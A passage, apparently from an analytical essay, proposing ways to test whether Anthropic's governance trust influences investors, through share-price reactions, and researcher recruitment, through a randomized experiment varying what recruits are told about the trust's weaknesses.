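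A similar test of investors would be harder. Anthropic's shares now trade every day, so an analyst could measure how they move relative to other AI stocks when the company unexpectedly strengthens or weakens the trust. But if the shares typically move 3% a day for unrelated reasons, reliably detecting a 1% effect would take about 36 such announcements, and Anthropic is unlikely to change its trust that often.

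Neither test would show whether people are attracted by safety or only by the appearance of it. Anthropic could test this by experimenting with its recruiting messages. It would send a short description of the trust to every researcher it approaches, and also tell a randomly chosen half about the trust's vacancies and the ways others can overrule it. Anthropic would count how many in each group agreed to an interview, then give everyone the full details before making offers. If the researchers who were told about the weaknesses were much less likely to agree, Anthropic could attract more researchers by making the trust stronger. If both groups were equally likely to agree, a weak trust would be as good for recruitment as a strong one.
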